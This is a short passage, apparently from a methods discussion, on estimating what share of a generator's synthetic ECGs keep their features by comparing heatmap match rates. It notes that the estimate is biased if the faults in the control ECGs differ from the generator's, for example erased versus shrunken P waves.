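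If heatmaps matched in 20% of pairs with lost features, the same share of preserved ECGs would produce matches in 41% of all pairs, and the margin of error would shrink to about four points. Both calculations assume that the researchers know the two match rates exactly and that the faults in the controls resemble the generator's. If the researchers measured the 20% rate by erasing whole P waves, but the generator makes P waves too small, its heatmaps could match far more often than 20% of the time, and the estimated share of preserved ECGs would be too high.
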